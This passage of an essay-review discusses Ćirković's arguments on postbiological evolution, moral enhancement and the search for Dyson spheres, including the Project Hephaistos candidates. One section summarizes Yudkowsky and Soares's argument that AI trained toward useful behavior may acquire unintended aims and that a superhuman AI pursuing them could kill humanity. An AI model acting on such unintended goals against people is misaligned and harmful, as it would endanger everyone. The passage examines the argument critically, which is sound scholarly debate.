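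Ćirković replies that evolutionary progress does not require earlier forms to die out. Prokaryotes, simple cells such as bacteria, survived the appearance of eukaryotes, the more complex cells that make up animals and plants, and even found new places to live. Microbes that live without oxygen survived the arrival of those that use it, and birds and lizards did well alongside mammals. Ćirković thinks many people wrongly assume that AI will exterminate us if it is the next step in evolution. He calls this "unsupported nonsense" and a dangerous case of crying wolf. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens, and that natural selection favors instincts to help one's descendants even when they are very different.

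Yet Ćirković puts managing existential risk before everything else, because extinction rules out every other choice. His examples of realistic risks are supervolcanoes, pandemics from synthetic biology and runaway climate change. If he is wrong to leave out AI, his own priorities would require him to take it very seriously.

Ćirković's examples show that a new form of life need not wipe out the old ones, but they don't show that extinction is unlikely. For that, he would also have to count the species that died out, and more than 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct, for many different reasons. He would also need comparable cases. Prokaryotes are an enormous group that could lose countless species and still survive, whereas humans are only one species. Ćirković offers the domestic cat as a reminder that eating birds is different from driving them extinct, but cats have helped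 wipe out many species of island birds.

The best-known argument that AI will kill everyone, made in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), does not depend on evolutionary succession. Ćirković cites the book only in a footnote. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not design their goals. Training rewards useful behavior, but it can leave a system with aims that nobody intended. A superhuman AI could pursue almost any such aim better with more matter and energy and with no humans in the way, so people would die even if it bore them no ill will. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution mostly to illustrate how unintended aims arise. It gave our ancestors a taste for energy-rich food, and we then invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them.

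To answer Yudkowsky and Soares, Ćirković would have to argue that developers can control an AI's goals, or that an AI with strange goals would lack the means or the motive to harm us. The survival of bacteria is irrelevant to both. Hanson's point doesn't help much either. Natural selection favors care for descendants because they carry copies of their ancestors' genes, and AIs carry none. Even biological children sometimes kill their parents. Ćirković and Bradbury also held that postbiological evolution would no longer be Darwinian, so the Darwinian past gives little reassurance about it.

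They made a better argument in 2006, when they suggested that advanced civilizations might leave younger ones alone because a civilization that develops independently may find a useful design that the older ones missed. This gives a powerful machine a motive to spare us, but only if it cares about new designs. The argument is also more plausible for neighbors thousands of light-years away than for an AI that needs land and electricity on Earth.

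### Becker's and Klee's objections

The other book in the review, *More Everything Forever* (2025), is by Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist. Becker says that most of humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions", and that bringing more "intelligence" to bear on them, "whatever that might mean", probably won't solve them. This directly challenges the Intelligence Principle. If intelligence is not a single quantity, it is unclear what a civilization would be increasing, and if our worst problems are social, more intelligence may not be what we most need. Becker also argues that even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, a person would be better off on Earth than in the kind of Mars base Elon Musk wants to build, because everyone in the base would die without supplies. He admits that he doesn't know what future to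 propose instead.

Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while wanting the state to stop companies from building it. But these views are compatible, because a hopeless project can still waste a lot of money and do harm. AI's progress is a bigger problem for Becker, because it makes superintelligence harder to dismiss as a fantasy.

Ćirković answers the claim about social problems with the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world", which he takes to include social solutions. If it does, Becker can say that laws and institutions are the technologies we need most. Rakić and Ćirković themselves blamed much of the difficulty with climate change on poor coordination. Ćirković has a better answer about Mars. A settlement would almost certainly depend on Earth at first, but it could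 later become independent, and that will happen sooner if people start sooner.

The philosopher Robert Klee had already criticized this sort of confidence in 2017. He had also argued against Thomas Nagel's claim that nothing that happens billions of years from now matters now. Klee thinks it matters today that the Sun will scorch the Earth in about a billion years and that humans probably won't escape to another star. Ćirković responded in a letter that such pessimism was immoral, and cited published schemes for avoiding the disaster, including one for moving the Earth farther from the Sun.

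In his reply, Klee points out that this scheme assumes perfectly circular orbits and involves sending objects of 10<sup>19</sup> kilograms toward the Earth, perhaps with nuclear explosives. He cannot imagine governments allowing it. He also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's warning that nobody can predict long-term social history, because so much of it consists of one-time events. As for immorality, he argues that moral judgments apply mainly to actions, and that a belief should follow the evidence unless a crisis is close, and he does not consider this one close.

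Klee calls humans "sloppy analogue animals", and many of his doubts about space travel are about human crews, who would suffer from blurred vision, weak muscles and boredom. Digital minds would have none of these problems, so Klee has given Ćirković a good reason to expect that any interstellar travelers will be postbiological. Popper's warning is much more damaging, because if historians can't predict what humans will do in 500 years, it is very hard to see how anyone could predict what humanity's digital successors will want in a million.

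### Simulating many futures

One way to heed Popper's warning is to explore many possible futures instead of predicting one. In his 2017 program, Ćirković calls for quantitative simulations of complex futures that include disasters as well as "eucatastrophes", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for sudden turns for the better.

Nobody seems to have simulated a civilization's path from enhancement to a postbiological state. Sandberg and Fabiano's model of moral enhancement, from the same special section, is probably the closest, but its 100 agents change only in how much they care about one another. Models of the whole world go back at least to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which tracked population, industry, food, resources and pollution, but not changes in human nature. A fuller model could test whether many paths lead to extinction, tyranny or post-personhood, which Rakić and Ćirković did not calculate.

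Ćirković is right that the model should include good surprises as well as disasters. For example, using invented numbers, if a civilization has a 10 percent chance of permanent collapse each century and disasters are the only sudden events, about one civilization in 200 lasts 5,000 years. If there is also a 5 percent chance per century of a breakthrough that ends the danger for good, a third of all civilizations reach safety, because breakthroughs are half as likely as collapse. If that chance is 1 percent, only one in eleven does. The result depends heavily on how likely such a breakthrough is, and nobody has any way to measure that.

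## Evidence from astronomy: is such a transition typical, and has anyone seen one?

Observing other civilizations could supply the missing probabilities. If astronomers found a hundred very old ones, we would know that lasting safety is possible and could start to estimate how common it is. Ćirković expects old civilizations to exist because most Earth-like planets are older than Earth.

### From old planets to old minds

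The astronomer Charles Lineweaver estimated in 2001 that three quarters of the Earth-like planets in the universe are older than Earth, and that the average one is older by 1.8 billion years, give or take 0.9 billion. Ćirković and Katić use a gap of about 2 billion years. In *Terrestrial Planets Across Space and Time* (2016), Erik Zackrisson and co-authors combined models of galaxy formation with estimates of how often different stars have planets. They found a mean age of about 7 billion years for rocky planets around Sun-like stars in the nearby universe. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the gap may be nearer 2.5 billion.

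Our ancestors went from stone tools to computers in roughly 3 million years, less than 0.2 percent of 2 billion years. If intelligence usually takes about as long to appear after a planet forms as it did on Earth, most other civilizations should be far ahead of us. The Intelligence Principle implies that they should have become postbiological long ago.

But we can't infer from a planet's age how long it has had minds, and most planets may have none. Our own existence doesn't show how common minds are, because anyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where they appeared, whether that happens on half of suitable planets or on one in a trillion.

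The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is probably very rare. Humans appeared fairly late in the period when Earth can support life, although the pace of evolution has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star. Carter proposed that evolution normally needs far longer than a star's lifetime to produce intelligence, so the few planets that succeed mostly do so late. If success takes *n* very improbable steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows as *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. With five steps, a planet that has had 6.5 billion years is about six times as likely to have succeeded as one that has had 4.5 billion, but if the younger planet's chance is one in a trillion, the older planet's is still only about six in a trillion.

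In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright dispute Carter's explanation. They suggest that complex life had to wait for the right conditions, such as enough oxygen, and then evolved fairly predictably. Some steps may look unique only because the first species to take them crowded out later ones. If this is right, it would help Ćirković a great deal, because improbable steps would no longer be needed to explain our late arrival, though they wouldn't be ruled out.

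Extra age can also be a disadvantage. Earth has only about a billion habitable years left, so a twin 2 billion years older would already have been uninhabitable for about a billion. Any inhabitants that had not already died out would have had to leave or protect themselves. Planets of smaller stars stay habitable longer, though it is unclear how many of them suit life.

Typicality can even count against the existence of old civilizations. If many of them have grown very large, most thinking beings belong to them, and a typical thinking being should expect to belong to one too, but we don't. The physicist Ken Olum, who made this argument in 2004, considered it a conflict between observation and the assumption that we are typical observers. Ćirković can reply that humanity is typical only of *young* civilizations, which seems sensible, but then he has to explain why we should be compared with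 that group, since the Copernican principle doesn't specify one.

### Are critics of enhancement anti-Copernican?

In *Enhancing a Person, Enhancing a Civilization*, Ćirković also uses the principle against critics of enhancement. He accuses them of taking an anti-Copernican attitude by treating present human nature as if it had a privileged place in the universe. The critics he cites include Fukuyama, Kass and the philosopher Mary Midgley.

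The charge may be fair against someone who claims that humans are the highest possible form of life, but not against someone who merely values human life as it is. A woman who learns that most people her age have moved to the city may still have good reasons to stay in her village. In the same way, even if 99 percent of civilizations became postbiological, we would still have to ask whether they were right to.

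An ordinary location doesn't make us unimportant either. The philosopher Guy Kahane, whose essay "Our Cosmic Insignificance" Ćirković cites, argues that our significance depends on what else of value exists, and that if we are the only intelligent life, we matter enormously. We can look to astronomy to learn whether we are alone, but not to decide what to preserve about ourselves.

### Are the survivors better than we are?

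Ćirković and Katić argue that any technological civilization will eventually be able to destroy itself, for example in a nuclear war, and will do so unless it learns to control its aggression. If moral enhancement is the best protection, as Persson and Savulescu claim, then unenhanced civilizations gradually disappear. Given enough time, nearly all the surviving civilizations would be morally enhanced, so any we detected would probably be morally superior to us.

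This argument works only if nothing else protects a civilization equally well. The stable totalitarian state that Rakić and Ćirković feared in 2016 might do so, because a regime that watches everyone could prevent nuclear war without being good.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10 of 100 civilizations are moral and 90 are tightly controlled, and each crisis spares 80 percent of the moral ones but only 40 percent of the controlled ones. After one crisis, 8 moral and 36 controlled civilizations remain, so the moral share is 18 percent. Each crisis doubles the ratio of moral to controlled civilizations, so after *n* crises it is 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 9. After four crises the ratio is 16 to 9, and the moral share is 64 percent.

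If moral and controlled civilizations survive equally often, the moral share stays at 10 percent however many crises there are. If the controlled ones survive each crisis slightly more often, 90 percent of the time against 80, the moral share falls to about 6 percent after four crises. Rakić and Ćirković's fears about surveillance make this case quite plausible. Even the favorable case leaves few civilizations for anyone hoping to find teachers, only about six of the 100 after four crises. After ten, 99 percent of survivors would be moral, but we should expect only one survivor.

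Other traits also help a civilization survive. Deflecting asteroids takes good engineering, and spreading to many planets protects a civilization whether it is cruel or kind. Sandberg and Fabiano's discussion of competing groups suggests that a society whose members are loyal to each other and ruthless toward outsiders might do very well. Astronomers would also tend to notice the survivors that use the most energy, and we have no reason to think those are the most virtuous.

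### KIC 8462852

Ćirković began his 2017 article by citing KIC 8462852, a star that had dimmed by up to 20 percent for days at a time. A planet the size of Jupiter would block less than 1 percent of the star's light. Ordinary explanations had failed, and some astronomers were discussing whether huge artificial structures might be passing in front of it.

A solid object blocks all colors equally, while fine dust blocks more blue light than red. Schaefer, Bentley and colleagues used this difference to test explanations for the star's dimming in *The KIC 8462852 Light Curve From 2015.75 to 2018.18* (2018). They took 19,176 images through four filters, from blue to near-infrared. Measured in magnitudes, astronomers' logarithmic scale of brightness, the dimming in the near-infrared was about 31 percent of that in blue, with the other two colors in between. Ordinary dust produces these proportions.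 They therefore ruled out any star, planet, solid body or opaque cloud as the cause.

Some of the grains were only about a tenth of a micron across. Starlight would quickly blow such small grains away, so the clouds must have formed within months. The Kepler space telescope had recorded the deepest dips years before these measurements, without color filters. But the star dims on every timescale from a day to a century, and Schaefer and colleagues concluded that the same process causes all the dimming. Ćirković lost an example, but he had said that his argument did not depend on this star.

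### Project Hephaistos

A more systematic approach is to look for Dyson spheres, hypothetical swarms or shells of structures that capture much of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. The captured energy must eventually escape as heat, so the structures would glow in the infrared. If they intercept a fraction *γ* of the starlight, the star dims to 1 − *γ* of its normal brightness and the rest reappears as infrared radiation. This method doesn't require anyone to send us a message, but it can't distinguish machine builders from biological ones, who might want the energy too.

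Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos – II*, searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. They compared the stars' brightness from visible to mid-infrared wavelengths with 220,745 models of stars that have partial Dyson spheres, with temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvins, that intercept at least a tenth of the light. About 11,000 stars fitted well. After removing stars in dusty nebulae, faint detections and visibly blended images, the team had seven candidates, labeled A to G. All were M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. The team acknowledged that brightness measurements alone essentially can't prove a Dyson sphere exists, because a thin disk of warm dust would look the same.

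Dust disks like this are extremely rare around M dwarfs, but a more ordinary possibility was that the infrared light came from a dusty galaxy far behind the star. The WISE satellite's images at the important wavelengths are blurred over 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so the star and a galaxy could fall inside the same blur. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, soon found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs very rarely emit steady radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes at their centers often do.

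Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) then reported much more detailed observations of G in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*. They found a compact source with a brightness temperature above 100 million kelvins, typical of such a black hole, and no radio emission from the star. The infrared light was centered on the star at short wavelengths but on the galaxy at the longer ones, where the supposed sphere had appeared.

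### The candidates in July 2026

Two studies in July 2026 dealt with most of the remaining candidates. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) examined the other six and three newer ones, H, I and J. They corrected for each star's motion, checked whether the infrared light was centered on the star, and looked for faint galaxies in deeper images. Near candidate C, for example, they found a probable galaxy 3.6 arcseconds from the star but only 0.4 arcseconds from the center of the infrared light. Candidates D and I showed no clear sign of contamination, and D had the smallest offset of all between the star and the center of the infrared light.

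The James Webb Space Telescope observed D and E in 2025. Its images can separate a star from a galaxy one arcsecond away, and Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues found a galaxy at about that distance from each star in *Project Hephaistos – IV* (2026). A Dyson sphere with the right temperature and brightness would be at most about 0.01 arcseconds across, so it could not look like a separate object. The spectra put both galaxies billions of light-years away. For D, the star supplies about 80 percent of the light at 5.6 microns but only about 2 percent at 15 microns. Neither star shows any sign of extra infrared light of its own.

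| Candidates | Evidence that a background galaxy produces the infrared excess |
|---|---|
| D, E | Direct: James Webb images and spectra |
| G | Direct: high-resolution radio images and the shifted infrared light |
| B, C | Strong: infrared light centered on another source |
| A | Suggestive: a radio source almost in line with the star |
| F, H, J | Ambiguous |
| I | Weak |

Candidate I therefore seems the best one left, but D looked just as free of contamination until a better telescope observed it. The lack of a radio source near I also does not rule out a galaxy of the suspected type, hot and heavily obscured by dust. Ren and colleagues checked 144 known galaxies of this type and found radio detections for only 12.

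Both early estimates of how often such alignments happen were wrong. Suazo and colleagues expected background galaxies to affect only a minority of their candidates. They calculated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, which gives two or three cases among the 200,000 or so stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues explain that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding its light. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases, which is too many because other checks would have rejected a lot of them.

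Ren and colleagues made the opposite mistake in 2024. They argued that hot, dusty galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates, at 9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per square arcsecond. Their source gives one per 31 square degrees, which is 9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per square *arcminute*, an area 3,600 times as large. With the correct figure, we should expect only about 0.4 of these galaxies within 3.25 arcseconds of any of the 5 million stars. Their conclusion may still be right, because the published counts cover brighter galaxies than most of those needed to explain the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues think that counting galaxies one magnitude fainter could reasonably raise the number tenfold, which would give about four.

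### What finding nothing can show

There is no positive evidence that any of the ten candidates is artificial, and other searches have also found nothing. How much weight these results deserve depends on how likely the searches were to detect advanced civilizations if they existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that there are advanced civilizations within range. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 9 percent if the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting them, but should barely change it if the search had only a 1 percent chance.

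Project Hephaistos was well suited to finding warm, partial spheres around nearby stars, but it would have missed a complete sphere, which would have hidden its star from the optical telescope that supplied the sample. An earlier paper from the project used more than 100 million stars to set upper limits on how common partial spheres are. In the most favorable case, at most about one star in 100,000 could have one.

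These results hardly affect the 2006 forecast by Ćirković and Bradbury, who expected cold computers near the edge of the Galaxy, tens of thousands of light-years away. A structure at 10 kelvins would emit most strongly at about 290 microns, and WISE did not observe at wavelengths beyond about 22 microns. Searches of whole galaxies come closer to testing the broader idea that advanced civilizations use enormous amounts of energy. According to *A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (2020), one such search found that at most 0.3 percent of nearby disk galaxies could contain a civilization that uses the energy of its entire galaxy.

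The same article gives a reason why enhancement might make civilizations harder to find. It classifies them by how they deal with their surroundings. Some change the environment, as we do with clothes and buildings, and others change themselves to fit it. The most advanced merge with it completely. A species that can redesign its own body doesn't need to heat a cold planet, so it might become more capable without using much more energy. In that case we would be most likely to find civilizations at about our own level, or beacons that advanced ones had built. If culture eventually merges into nature, as Ćirković suggested in 2018, advanced civilizations would also be harder to find.

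Rakić and Katić go further and offer human limitations as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations if there are many. They suggest that we may be unable to perceive other minds, which might even live around us on Earth. This is possible, and it would be arrogant to assume that human senses and instruments can detect everything. But if it is true, we can't infer anything either way from the silence, and researchers following Ćirković's program would have nothing to observe.

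The 2006 forecast is easier to test. If sensitive far-infrared telescopes found only dust in the outskirts of many spiral galaxies, Ćirković and Bradbury would have to conclude that such civilizations are very rare, don't want as much computation as possible, or compute too slowly to produce detectable heat.
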